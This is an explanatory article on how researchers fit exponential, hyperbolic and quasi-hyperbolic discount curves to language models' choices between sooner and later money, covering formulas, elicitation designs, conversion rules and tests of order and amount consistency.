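# Fitting Exponential, Hyperbolic and Quasi-Hyperbolic Discount Curves to Language Models' Choices

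## What do exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discount curves say?

A discount curve describes how the value of a reward falls as the wait for it grows. Economists and psychologists fit such curves to people's choices between less money soon and more money later. Researchers now also fit them to the choices of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The most widely used curves are the exponential, the hyperbolic and the quasi-hyperbolic. They differ in how fast value falls at different points in the wait, which considerably affects how much a reward is worth after a long delay and whether a chooser sticks to a plan.

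Researchers fit discount curves to choices between a smaller-sooner option, such as $100 today, and a larger-later option, such as $150 in a year. *Time Preference* (Cheung, 2024) describes a typical experiment as a series of these choices in which the researcher varies the amounts and the dates. If the choice is between $100 today and $100 in a year, waiting earns nothing, and practically everyone takes the money now. As the later amount rises, it reaches an indifference point, where the chooser takes each option equally often. Researchers can look for this point with a fixed list of amounts or by adjusting the amount after each answer.

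The discount function D(t) is the present value of one unit of reward that arrives after delay t, with D(0) = 1. If $200 in 12 months is worth the same as $100 now, the indifference point is $200 and the indifference multiplier M(12) is 200/100 = 2, so D(12) = 1/M(12) = 0.5.

That last step assumes that $200 is worth twice as much as $100. If value grew with the square root of money, $200 would be worth only 1.41 times as much, and the same answer would give D(12) = 0.71. Cheung warns that researchers who overlook this may conclude that a chooser is more impatient than she is. The arithmetic below uses the simple case, in which value is proportional to money.

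### The formulas and the rates they imply

The three discount functions are:

- Exponential: D(t) = exp(−rt), or equivalently δ^t with δ = exp(−r).
- Hyperbolic: D(t) = 1/(1 + kt).
- Quasi-hyperbolic: D(0) = 1, and D(t) = βδ^t for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Higher values of r and k mean more impatience. In the quasi-hyperbolic formula, β applies the same extra discount to every delayed reward. A β below 1 represents present bias, and a β of 1 makes the formula exponential.

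The discount rate is the proportion of its remaining value that a reward loses per unit of extra delay. *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) defines it as −D′(t)/D(t), the slope of the discount curve divided by its height, with the sign flipped. The exponential curve exp(−rt) has slope −r·exp(−rt), so its discount rate is r at every delay. The hyperbolic curve 1/(1 + kt) has slope −k/(1 + kt)², so its discount rate is k/(1 + kt), which starts at k and shrinks towards zero as t grows.

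The quasi-hyperbolic function is defined over whole periods, so its discount rate is measured from one period to the next. Value is multiplied by βδ between now and period 1, and by δ over each later period. The discount rate is therefore −ln δ per period, plus an additional −ln β in the first.

### One indifference point, three curves

Take the chooser with D(12) = 0.5, and count in months. The exponential curve through that point has r = ln 2/12, about 0.058 per month. The hyperbola has k = 1/12, about 0.083. A quasi-hyperbolic curve with β = 0.7 needs δ^12 = 0.5/0.7, which makes δ about 0.972. At other delays the three curves part company:

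| Delay | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Quasi-hyperbolic (β = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 month | 0.944 | 0.923 | 0.681 |
| 6 months | 0.707 | 0.667 | 0.592 |
| 12 months | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 24 months | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.357 |
| 60 months | 0.031 | 0.167 | 0.130 |

To give up $100 today, the chooser would want to receive, in five years, $3,200 on the exponential curve, $600 on the hyperbola and about $768 on the quasi-hyperbolic curve. A single answer about a 12-month delay is not enough to identify which curve the chooser follows.

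The gaps between the curves come from their different discount rates. The exponential chooser discounts at a constant 5.8% per month. The hyperbolic chooser's monthly rate starts at 8.3% and falls to 4.2% by month 12 and 1.4% by month 60. The quasi-hyperbolic chooser applies a 30% penalty to anything that is not immediate, then discounts at a constant 2.8% per month. Because this rate stays constant while the hyperbolic rate keeps falling, the quasi-hyperbolic curve is above the hyperbolic curve at month 24 but below it by month 60.

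A β of 0.7 makes the initial drop easy to see, but it is a strong present bias for money. Cheung, Tymula and Wang, in *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, pooled 86 studies and estimated β at 0.938 for money and 0.750 for non-monetary rewards. With β = 0.938 and the same D(12) = 0.5, the value at 60 months is 0.040, close to the exponential's 0.031. A present bias of that size is easier to see at short delays. At one month, the quasi-hyperbolic curve is at 0.890 and the exponential is at 0.944.

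### Preference reversals

A preference reversal occurs when someone chooses the larger-later option while both rewards are distant, then switches to the smaller-sooner one when it becomes immediate. *The additive property of the inconsistency degree in intertemporal decision making* (Destefano and Martinez, 2010) gives the example of a person who prefers $15 in a year and a week to $10 in a year, yet prefers $10 today to $15 in a week. In both choices, waiting an extra week brings an extra $5.

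The three curves in the table handle such cases differently. Offer $100 today or $150 in 12 months. On every curve the later payment is worth $75 now, so every chooser takes the $100. Now push both payments back by five years, to $100 in 60 months or $150 in 72 months:

- On the exponential curve the present values are $3.13 and $2.34, and the chooser still takes the smaller-sooner option.
- On the hyperbola they are $16.67 and $21.43, and the chooser waits for the $150.
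- On the quasi-hyperbolic curve they are $13.02 and $13.95, and the chooser again waits.

An exponential chooser's preference between two options stays the same when both are delayed equally. Adding the same front-end delay t to both options multiplies both values by exp(−rt), which doesn't change which is larger. For example, a chooser who requires $200 in return for delaying $100 by 12 months will require the same amount whether the 12 months start today or in ten years.

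On the hyperbolic curve, the later reward needed to justify a 12-month wait falls as the wait moves further into the future. It is $200 if the wait starts today, $150 if it starts in a year and $117 if it starts in five years. On the quasi-hyperbolic curve, it is $200 if the smaller reward is immediate and $140 if that reward is delayed at all, even by a month. Both curves permit reversals but don't require them, since a chooser on either curve would always wait for $250.

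Hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic choosers also switch at different times. With the $150 offer, the hyperbolic chooser switches to the $100 once it is less than a year away, while the quasi-hyperbolic chooser switches only when the $100 is available immediately. Experimenters usually ask about near and distant pairs in the same session and infer the reversal from the two answers. Cheung describes returning at the later date and asking again as a more direct test.

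### Where the curves come from

Economists usually trace exponential discounting to a 1937 paper by Paul Samuelson. According to *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, a later study of that paper, Samuelson mainly wanted a way to measure utility and dealt with choice over time only indirectly. The hyperbolic form comes from psychology. Cheung credits it to Mazur (1987), and Laibson traces the wider family to Chung and Herrnstein's 1961 work on animal behaviour.

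Phelps and Pollak used the quasi-hyperbolic form in 1968 to model altruism between generations, and Laibson later borrowed it to model conflict within one person. The form reproduces the hyperbola's high short-run discount rate and keeps most of the exponential's convenient algebra. Laibson was interested in commitment, since a consumer who expects to be impatient next year has a reason to lock savings away this year.

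Pooled human data usually show discount rates that decline with delay. Benhabib, Bisin and Schotter (2010), in *Present-bias, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, and fixed costs*, found high rates that fell with both delay and amount, as in most earlier work. In *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, the hyperbola fitted better than the exponential for the group's median indifference points and for individuals. But Destefano and Martinez note that the hyperbola overestimates a reward's value at short delays and underestimates it at long ones, which is why some psychologists add a further exponent.

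Individuals' discount curves can also look quite different from the pooled curve. Ericson and Noor (2015), in *Delay Functions as the Foundation of Time Preference*, classed more than half of their sample as exponential under the standard assumption that the effect of delay is separate from the value of the amount. But they rejected that assumption for 68% of the sample, so the classification is doubtful.

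This history does not settle which curve fits a language model's choices. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) call it an open empirical question whether the form used for humans fits these systems at all.

### What counts as a choice by a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the software draws the next token from them. If the prompt labels the two options A and B and asks for just one letter, the choice is a single draw.

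Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that this procedure is mathematically identical to the random utility model, in which economists treat a choice as value plus noise. The logits stand in for value. The noise has a scale that the user can often set, the temperature T. Leaving aside every token except the two labels, the probability of the later option is

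P(later) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u_L − u_S)/T)),

where u_L and u_S are the logits of the later and the sooner option. With a gap of 1 in favour of the later option, the model picks it 73% of the time at T = 1, 62% at T = 2 and 99% at T = 0.2. As T approaches zero it picks it every time. With no gap the split is even at any temperature. For one-letter answers, then, temperature changes how abruptly the choices flip around the indifference point and leaves the point itself where it is. Buchanan and Foster applied this to choices about risk, but the algebra is the same for choices about time.

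A researcher can therefore record either the letter the model outputs or the probability the model assigned to it. Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, illustrate the difference with a price cut on a brand of nappies. A cut that raises the probability of buying that brand from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the most likely answer, but a far bigger rise, from 0.01 to 0.49, does not.

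Sun and Zhang prove that at temperature 1 the average of many sampled answers converges on the average probability. Both records therefore measure the same thing given enough runs, but probabilities need fewer runs. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 16 prices and 1,000 runs per price, sampled answers would have needed roughly 24 times as many runs to estimate purchase shares as precisely as the probabilities did.

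When a model reasons before answering, temperature can change both the indifference point and the noise around it. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of how stable models' preferences are, gives two versions of its question. One requires only a letter, and the other invites the model to think first and then finish with a line giving its answer. In the second version, the probability of A or B depends on the reasoning the model has just written, which varies from run to run and is also affected by temperature.

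Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that reasoning strengthened present bias in a model with 4 billion parameters but made one with 8 billion more patient.

The choice of which token to read also matters. *My Answer is C* (2024) tested older chat models on multiple-choice questions and found that the option with the highest probability at the first token often differed from the answer the model then wrote. For Llama2-7b-Chat on a test of general knowledge, the two disagreed 51.4% of the time. Sun and Zhang avoid this problem by taking the probability at the token that determines the choice, wherever it falls in the answer.

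Researchers have little control over any of this with several leading models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature out of their requests, and reasoning is always on, though its depth is adjustable. On OpenAI's developer forum, users in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quote an error message saying that token probabilities are not available for reasoning models. So researchers have to ask the same question many times and count the answers, as Buchanan and Foster do with closed models.

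A two-way question makes the model pick an option even if it has no preference. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could also answer that they had no preference or that it depended. When asked directly for their preferences, they gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. The study was about competing values, not money and delay, so its percentages do not apply here. Still, a model could split its answers 50:50 between $100 now and $200 later because it values the two about equally or because it is not weighing them against each other at all.

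A language model's "discount rate" describes its choices under particular prompts and settings. It does not show whether the model wants anything, now or later. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) give a practical reason for this caution in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They estimated models' social and environmental preferences with standard questionnaires and choice tasks, but the estimates did not consistently predict what the same models did in three cooperation games. Their own account of play in those games includes a discount factor, which they class with limited planning and random lapses as part of how a model turns preferences into decisions, not as a preference.

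## How do a model's answers become indifference points?

In these experiments, a language model outputs a letter, a row number or a sum of money. A researcher has to convert a set of these answers into the one amount at which the model is indifferent, which gives a point on the discount curve. The estimate depends on both how the questions are asked and the rule used to convert the answers.

### Four ways of asking

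A researcher can fix a grid of amounts and delays in advance and give the model each combination as a separate choice. *EconEvals* (2025), a set of economic tests for language models, offers $100 now against a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. For the one-year delay, the larger sum ranges from $101 to $120 in $1 steps. The full grid has 240 questions, each asked 20 times, for a total of 4,800 answers per model.

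They swap the order of the options in half of the repeats, in case a model chooses by position. *Utility Engineering* (2025) also varies the order and records the share of answers that each option receives. But a model that always picks the first option will then split 50:50 between the options at every amount, so it will look indifferent throughout. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found something close to this in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model from Alibaba. When it was given a deadline, 47–53% of its choices were for an investment that would pay out too late, and the near-even split came from the order of the options.

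Which amount varies also matters. *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) kept the later sum at $1,000 and varied the immediate one between $0 and $1,000, over delays from one month to 50 years. If value is proportional to money, D(t) is the immediate sum at indifference divided by 1,000, so the grid covers the full range from 0 to 1. If the later sum varies instead, the grid needs an upper limit, and a very impatient model may still prefer the immediate sum at that limit.

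Titration by bisection needs far fewer questions. The researcher asks about the middle of a range and keeps the half that contains the indifference point, judging by the answer. For example, suppose a chooser is indifferent between $100 now and $200 in 12 months, and the researcher searches delayed amounts between $100 and $2,000. The chooser waits at $1,050, $575, $337.50 and $218.75, takes the $100 at $159.38 and $189.06, and waits again at $203.91. These seven answers narrow the range to about $15.

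But one stray answer can ruin the estimate, because the search never returns to a half it has ruled out. If the same chooser accidentally takes the $100 when the delayed amount is $1,050, the search moves to higher amounts, the chooser waits every time after that, and the estimate settles at about $1,050. This raises the implied k from 0.083 to 0.79 per month.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues ran up to 20 steps of bisection on each item of the Kirby questionnaire, a standard set of 27 money choices for people. They had the model output its most probable token every time, so random sampling could not affect the answers. A model's choice may still flip back and forth as the amount rises, which creates several boundaries, and bisection finds only one of them. The researchers logged each search to check consistency, but a strict bisection can't produce a contradictory log because every new question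 tests an amount between the highest the model has refused and the lowest it has accepted.

When a model still chose the immediate reward over a delayed one 20 times as large, the researchers recorded "no boundary found" and interpreted it as extreme present bias. This is a censored point, which shows only that M, the ratio of delayed to immediate reward at which the model is indifferent, is above 20. A model that discounts steeply at every delay would produce the same record, and so would one that always answers "now".

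A multiple price list sets out the choices as a table. If one prompt contains all the rows, the researcher can ask for a choice on each row or for the number of the row where the model switches. Asking for the row number allows only one switch, so the answer can't reveal inconsistent choices. *I Choose For You* (2026), an experiment with people, imposes the same restriction by filling in all the other rows when a participant clicks on one. The restriction suits that experiment because its theory assumes a single indifference point. A researcher testing a language model, however, is partly trying to find out whether it has a single indifference point.

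With one row per prompt, a price list is just a fixed grid of questions. The model can't see the other rows, so its answers may be inconsistent across them, and it gets no hint about what range of amounts the researcher considers reasonable. The nearest evidence on how much this matters comes from a different task. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), models scored a business venture on ten criteria, either in ten separate prompts or in one form. Most scores differed slightly to moderately between the two formats, though GPT-4o's scores on one criterion differed a lot.

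The simplest method is to ask the model directly for the equivalent amount. *Temporal Discounting in Software Engineering* (2019) calls this a matching task. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) uses a version for purchases, asking what sum, positive or negative, would make a user indifferent between two offers. An open question has no grid or cap, so the answer can fall outside a plausible range. In *Artificial Finance* (2025), four of seven models gave answers that imply a δ above 1, meaning that money gains value as the wait grows. The study takes this as a sign of incoherent reasoning. A grid that starts with equal amounts would not have revealed it, since those models would have chosen to wait every time.

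### One price list, worked through

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) gave 12 models a price list of eight questions in a single prompt. The later option is always 20 cents in four weeks. The sooner option arrives in one week and falls by one cent per question, from 20 cents in question 1 to 13 cents in question 8. The model returns only the number of the first question where it prefers to wait.

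Suppose it returns 5. It would take 17 cents in one week, but not 16, over 20 cents in four weeks. The midpoint is 16.5 cents and the ratio is 16.5/20 = 0.825. Because both payments are delayed, this ratio is D(4)/D(1), not D(4). The three curves give:

- Exponential: exp(−3r) = 0.825, so r = 0.064 per week.
- Hyperbolic: (1 + k)/(1 + 4k) = 0.825, so k = 0.175/2.3 = 0.076 per week.
- Quasi-hyperbolic: βδ⁴/(βδ) = δ³ = 0.825, so δ = 0.938 per week, and β cancels.

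Each form has one parameter to set and one number to match, so each fits any answer perfectly. The table shows the fits for some other answers and extends the curves to one year.

| First switch | Midpoint | r per week | k per week | D(52), exponential | D(52), hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 2 | 19.5 cents | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.645 | 0.690 |
| Question 3 | 18.5 cents | 0.026 | 0.028 | 0.259 | 0.409 |
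| Question 5 | 16.5 cents | 0.064 | 0.076 | 0.036 | 0.202 |
| Question 7 | 14.5 cents | 0.107 | 0.145 | 0.004 | 0.117 |

A second list with the same three-week gap further in the future would distinguish the exponential from the hyperbola. If the payments came in 52 and 55 weeks, the indifference point for the model that answered 5 would again be 16.5 cents under the exponential curve, but 19.1 cents under the hyperbola.

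A list of this kind can measure β only if the sooner payment is immediate. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) used paired lists to measure present bias in 2,058 Americans, then built language-model imitations of them from their survey answers. One list offers $6 in six weeks or less money in five weeks, and the other offers $6 in one week or less money now. Someone who is indifferent at $5.50 on the delayed list and $5.00 on the immediate one has a β of 5.00/5.50 = 0.91.

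Mazyaki and colleagues tested two models each from OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-4o, Grok-3, DeepSeek-reasoner and Llama 3.1. Newer models have since replaced most of them. The imputed discount factors run from 0.62 to 0.95. The midpoint rule would give 0.675 for a switch at question 8 and 0.975 for a switch at question 2, so Mazyaki and colleagues must have converted the answers in some other way.

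The main measure is the difference in a model's average discount factor between a prompt telling it to be future-oriented and one telling it to be present-oriented. The largest possible difference is 0.33, and only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came near it. Some models, including GPT-4o, discounted more steeply when told to be future-oriented. Telling the models that they were people living in Iran, the USA or Europe had no clear effect.

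The raw answers are hard to interpret as preferences. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, while answers from Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o varied so widely that the researchers compare these models to random number generators. A model that picked numbers from 1 to 8 at random would average 4.5, which converts into a plausible discount rate. The format also has no number for "never", so a model that would take even 13 cents rather than wait has to misreport its preference.

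The researchers also asked the models to explain their answers. One DeepSeek model answered 7, then 5 when given the list afresh, which cuts its k from 0.145 to 0.076. It identified the list as a classic experiment, mentioned that people discount hyperbolically, and described its answer as an estimate of what a person would choose. An explanation given afterwards may not describe how the model reached its number, and in this one the model gave the step from 14 to 20 cents as a rise of about 30%, when it is 43%. But if the explanation is roughly right, the list measured what the model had learned about human experiments.

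### Four rules for reading the answers

Suppose a researcher offers $100 now against a later sum in 12 months and asks eight times at each amount. The model takes the $100 every time when the later sum is $100, $101, $110 or $150. At $200 it takes the $100 only twice, at $500 five times, and at $1,000 and $10,000 never. Most of its answers therefore switch to waiting at $200, back at $500, and to waiting again at $1,000. The same answers give very different results under different rules:

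| Rule | Indifference multiplier | k per month |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the first switching row | 1.73 | 0.06 |
| Midpoint of the last switching row | 7.07 | 0.51 |
| 50% crossing | 1.82, 3.68 or 5.74 | 0.07, 0.22 or 0.40 |
| Logistic fit | 3.5 | 0.21 |
| Average over the whole grid | 3.3 | 0.19 |

These figures use a logarithmic scale, on which the midpoint of $150 and $200 is the square root of their product, $173.

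The midpoint rule suits a price list with a single switch. Andreoni and Sprenger (2012) point out in *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets* that a switch identifies an interval, not a point. In the 20-cent list, an answer of 5 is compatible with any r between 0.054 and 0.074 per week. The estimate also depends on value being proportional to money. With the square-root rule, r for that answer would be 0.032, half as large.

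Some studies use one end of the interval instead of the midpoint. Toubia and colleagues take the lowest sooner amount that a person accepts and convert it to an annual rate. If the later amount is $6 in a week, a lowest accepted amount of $5.75 gives 814% a year, while $5.50, the next row on the list, gives about 9,100%. If a person switches several times, they still use the lowest accepted amount and ignore the rest. If a person never switches, they record the rate as not available. Dropping these cases from an average can bias it, because a list without a switch may come from an extremely patient or impatient chooser.

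The 50% crossing method estimates an indifference point from repeated answers to each question. The researcher finds the two neighbouring amounts between which the share choosing to wait passes one half, and interpolates between them. Ross and colleagues collected 100 answers per question for this purpose, which gives a true share of 50% a standard error of 5 percentage points, compared with 11 for 20 answers. If the share crosses one half several times, the method gives several points and no way to choose between them. Ross and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding models whose choices were not monotone, which left three of nine. If the share never reaches one half, the indifference point is censored.

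A logistic fit draws a smooth S-shaped curve through all the shares at once:

P(later) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a + b·ln m))),

where m is the later amount divided by the immediate one. The curve passes 50% at m = exp(−a/b), which is the estimate of M. This is the random utility model again, with b measuring how abruptly the choices flip. Several switches produce a flatter curve and a less certain estimate, but still only one crossing. If b is close to zero, as with a model that chooses by position, the ratio a/b can be almost anything.

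The fit is also unreliable when the share choosing to wait never crosses 50%. If the share reaches only 30% at the largest amount, the formula puts the crossing beyond the grid, where only the assumed curve supports the estimate. If the model never waits, the data don't determine a finite value for M. With a perfectly clean switch, the best-fitting b is infinite, and any crossing between the two rows on either side of the switch fits equally well. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) fits surfaces over amount and delay together and traces their 50% line, though the surfaces were not monotone for most of its models.

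Researchers can also estimate a discount rate without finding indifference points. *EconEvals* searches for the annual interest rate, from 0% to 20%, that best predicts the model's choices, and uses the remaining gap between predicted and actual choices as a measure of unreliability. A model that always took the $100 would be assigned a rate of 20%, the top of the search range. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) estimates the discount rate from the likelihood of each choice.

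### Averaging over the whole grid

If a model's answers are not monotone, a researcher can measure the share of the grid where the model chooses the immediate option, instead of looking for a boundary. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, convert that share into an "area-equivalent indifference multiplier". They tested Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, with its reasoning switched off.

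In each prompt, a user asks whether to take one sum of money now or another after a delay. The later sum is 1, 1.01, 1.1, 1.5, 2, 5, 10 or 100 times the immediate one. There are 12 delays, from one hour to ten years, and eight scale factors, which vary the immediate sum between $30 and $800. This gives 8 × 12 × 8 = 768 prompts.

For each delay t, let qᵢ be the fraction of immediate choices at multiplier mᵢ, pooled over the eight scale factors. The multipliers go on a log scale as zᵢ = ln mᵢ. Each one receives a bin whose edges lie halfway to its neighbours, eᵢ = ½(zᵢ + zᵢ₊₁), except that the first bin starts at ln 1 = 0 and the last ends at ln 100. With bin widths wᵢ = eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁, the multiplier is

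M(t) = exp(z_min + Σ wᵢqᵢ), where z_min = 0 on this grid.

If the model switches once and cleanly, the sum stops at the edge between two bins, and M(t) is the geometric mean of the values on either side of the switch. For example, a switch between 2 and 5 gives √10, or 3.16. In the 12-month example, where the answers are irregular, the first four bins add up to 0.549 and the total is 0.549 + 0.25 × 0.602 + 0.625 × 0.805 = 1.203, so M is e^1.203, or 3.33.

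The spacing of the grid enters through the widths, which are very uneven:

| Multiplier | Bin width | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.1% |
| 1.01 | 0.048 | 1.0% |
| 1.1 | 0.198 | 4.3% |
| 1.5 | 0.299 | 6.5% |
| 2 | 0.602 | 13.1% |
| 5 | 0.805 | 17.5% |
| 10 | 1.498 | 32.5% |
| 100 | 1.151 | 25.0% |

The multipliers 10 and 100 carry more than half the weight, although few choosers would find those offers hard to decide on. If a model switches cleanly between 2 and 5 but also takes the immediate sum whenever the later one is 100 times larger, its M rises from 3.16 to 10. A similar lapse at 1.01 would change M by only 5%. Mráz and Shenk acknowledge that a different grid could change the shape of the curve.

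Pooling over the scale factors also hides some information. A model that waits in half of its choices could be answering erratically, or it could be reliably waiting when the sums are large and taking the earlier payment when they are small.

The unmodified model's multipliers had a geometric mean of 2.67 over the 12 delays when the most probable token was chosen at every step, and 3.22 with five sampled answers per prompt at temperature 0.8. We can't calculate r or k from either mean, because each combines delays of an hour with delays of ten years. A model with a multiplier of 1 at six of the delays and 7.1 at the other six would also have a geometric mean of 2.67. Fitting a discount curve requires the 12 separate values.

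If a model always chooses the immediate option at some delay, all the qᵢ equal 1, the widths add up to ln 100, and M(t) is capped at 100, whatever the true value. A model that always waits gets an M(t) of 1, even if it would have accepted less money later.

This happened when Mráz and Shenk altered the model's internal activations to push it towards short-term answers. At the strongest setting, applied at one layer, the model took the immediate sum in every usable answer at ten years, so they mark that point as censored. The geometric mean for this setting was 8.34, with the censored point entered as 100. If the true ten-year value were 1,000, the mean would be about 10.1. An equally strong push in the other direction brought the mean down to 1.12. The cap may therefore understate the gap between the two settings, but it doesn't change which mean is higher.

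## Do models' choices meet the conditions that any discount curve assumes?

A researcher can calculate an r or a k from almost any set of answers, including those of a model that always picks the first option. The result describes a preference only if the choices change with amount and delay as a discounter's would. The exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic curves all assume four things, and a researcher can test each of them before fitting anything:

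- **More money is never worse.** Keep the dates fixed and raise the later amount. The share of answers that choose to wait should never fall.
- **A longer wait is never better.** Keep the amounts fixed and lengthen the wait. The share choosing to wait should never rise.
- **Order and labels don't matter.** Swap the two options, or rename A and B as X and Y. The model should choose the same payment as before.
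- **One curve serves all amounts.** Multiply both amounts by the same number. The model should make the same choice.

The last condition holds if value is proportional to money. A chooser then waits for y instead of taking x now when D(t)·y > x, and multiplying both amounts by c doesn't change which side is larger. The condition also holds if value is proportional to the square root of money, because √c cancels from both sides. In a random utility model, larger sums can make the choices more consistent, but the ratio of x to y at which the chooser picks each option half the time stays the same.

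### More money and longer waits

*Sparks of Rationality* tests the first two conditions with two sets of choices. In the first set, the model chooses between $11 to $80 today and about $25, $55 or $85 after 7 to 180 days. The second set has seven pairs of amounts, from $6 or $7 to $40 or $57, with two, four or six weeks between the payments. In half of these pairs, the sooner payment is also delayed. The prompt includes an instruction to weigh the payoff of waiting against the length of the wait.

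The study then fits a surface to the choices:

P(later) = 1/(1 + exp(−(b₀ + b_d·d + b_p·p))),

where d is the delay between the payments and p is the premium, the later amount divided by the sooner one, minus 1. A discounter should have a positive b_p and a negative b_d. The line along which the model waits half the time then slopes upwards, so longer delays need larger premiums. For a hyperbolic chooser whose sooner payment is immediate, the line is p = kd. With k = 0.083 per month, the required premium is 8.3% for one month and 100% for 12.

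The tests covered open models from Alibaba, Meta and the Allen Institute for AI, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Most of them, including several that reasoned before answering, did not show the expected pattern. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B accepted a smaller premium for a longer wait, so its line sloped downwards, which no discount curve with a positive rate can produce.

The clearest result came from Qwen3-8B, which required larger premiums for longer delays with reasoning on or off, although it discounted only weakly over short delays. Switching reasoning on changed the premiums it required, so the model has a different discount schedule in each mode.

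The second set of choices allows a more direct check than a single surface, which can't show which choices caused a slope in the wrong direction. Each pair of amounts appears with waits of two, four and six weeks from today, and the share choosing to wait should fall or stay the same as the wait gets longer.

Models that reasoned did comply more often with the four axioms of expected utility theory that the study uses as general tests of rationality. For example, transitivity requires that a model prefer A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C. But none of the four axioms involves delay, so a model could satisfy them all while always preferring to wait longer for the same money.

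In one such case, Rios-Sialer and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer as a person in treatment for heroin addiction and to reason before choosing. It chose $54 in 117 days over $54 today, saying that waiting might help with impulse control. Anyone who discounts would take the money today, and a chooser who doesn't discount would be indifferent between the two payments.

Qwen3-4B, answering as an adult with a stable job, took $31 today over $620 in a week and mentioned inflation as a reason not to wait. This choice breaks none of the four conditions, though it may look like the worse mistake. It implies a k of at least 19/7, or about 2.7 per day, at which a dollar due tomorrow is worth at most 27 cents today. The difficulty is in fitting the model's other answers with the same k.

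A model can also satisfy the first condition by ignoring the amounts, as GPT-3.5 did when it took the earlier reward whatever its size. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested sensitivity to amounts by offering $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years. GPT-5.4 chose the later payment in 62.5% of answers when it was $100,000, and in all of them when it was $300,000 or $500,000. Claude Opus 4.7's share rose from 81.2% to 100%. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's share rose from 93.8% to 100%, then fell back to 93.8%. With 32 prompts at each amount, that fall is a difference of two answers, which is too small to show that a larger sum made the model less likely to choose the later payment.

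A different kind of failure appears when the offer seems too good. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to decide for a user whether to accept money for an inconvenience, such as waiting for an appointment. The wait is the inconvenience rather than a delay before payment, so the prices are not discount rates. Most models switched sharply between refusing and accepting, and were more likely to accept when the pay was higher or the wait was shorter.

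But every model undervalued or refused money that came with no inconvenience in at least one of the study's four scenarios. When asked why, models often described an offer of money for no wait as suspicious. Some models also tended to refuse exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 even though they accepted slightly smaller sums. The explanations suggest that the models' choices depended on whether the offer seemed credible as well as on its size. Discounting experiments also use round sums, so a refusal of this kind could be mistaken for impatience.

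### Order and labels

Rios-Sialer and colleagues used the same $20,000 investment to test whether the order of the options matters. They gave 30 models 960 prompts each, varying the later amount, the order, the labels, the wording of the scenario and the deadline. There were nine deadlines, from one month to 50 years, and a version with none. Order stability is the share of matched prompts for which a model chooses the same investment in both orders:

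| Deadline | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 1 year | 23% | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 years | 65% | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 years | 83% | 6% | 100% | 94% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 98% | 73% |

The prompts with a deadline mostly test planning, because the model has to choose the option with the greatest benefit for a stated time horizon. If that horizon is two years, only the six-month investment can pay out in time, so even an extremely patient chooser should take it. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's failures at one to five years therefore show that it can't apply the deadline, and they are weak evidence of how it discounts.

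Choices that meet the conditions are also hard to interpret. Claude models chose the six-month investment at almost every deadline under ten years and the ten-year investment when the deadline was ten years. Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute this pattern to a simple cutoff.

Without a deadline, the choice depends on how the model trades money against time, which is what a discount curve describes. All four models in the table were 92–98% stable here. At 92%, the choice changed with the order in four of the model's 48 matched pairs.

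Two other models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the ten-year investment in 100% of answers when it was listed second and 23% when it was listed first. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 94% and 17%. Each model's choice must therefore have changed with the order in at least 77% of matched pairs. Pooling the two orders gives 62% and 55% for the later investment, but these figures mostly reflect a habit of choosing the second option rather than a mild preference for waiting.

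Changing the labels from a and b to x and y usually mattered less. Most models' choices were almost perfectly stable at the six-month and ten-year deadlines, but several models were less stable at deadlines in between, where order also had its largest effect. Changing the wording of the scenario moved some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points.

High stability on these investments doesn't guarantee high stability at an indifference point. The later payment is at least five times the sooner one, and an exponential chooser would wait for it at any rate below about 17% a year. A small preference for one position can't overturn such a lopsided choice. In their experiments on risk, Buchanan and Foster found that twelve models ranked investments consistently and rejected those with both lower returns and higher risk. But an option's position affected how strongly a model favoured it,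 though this changed the choice only when the model was close to indifferent.

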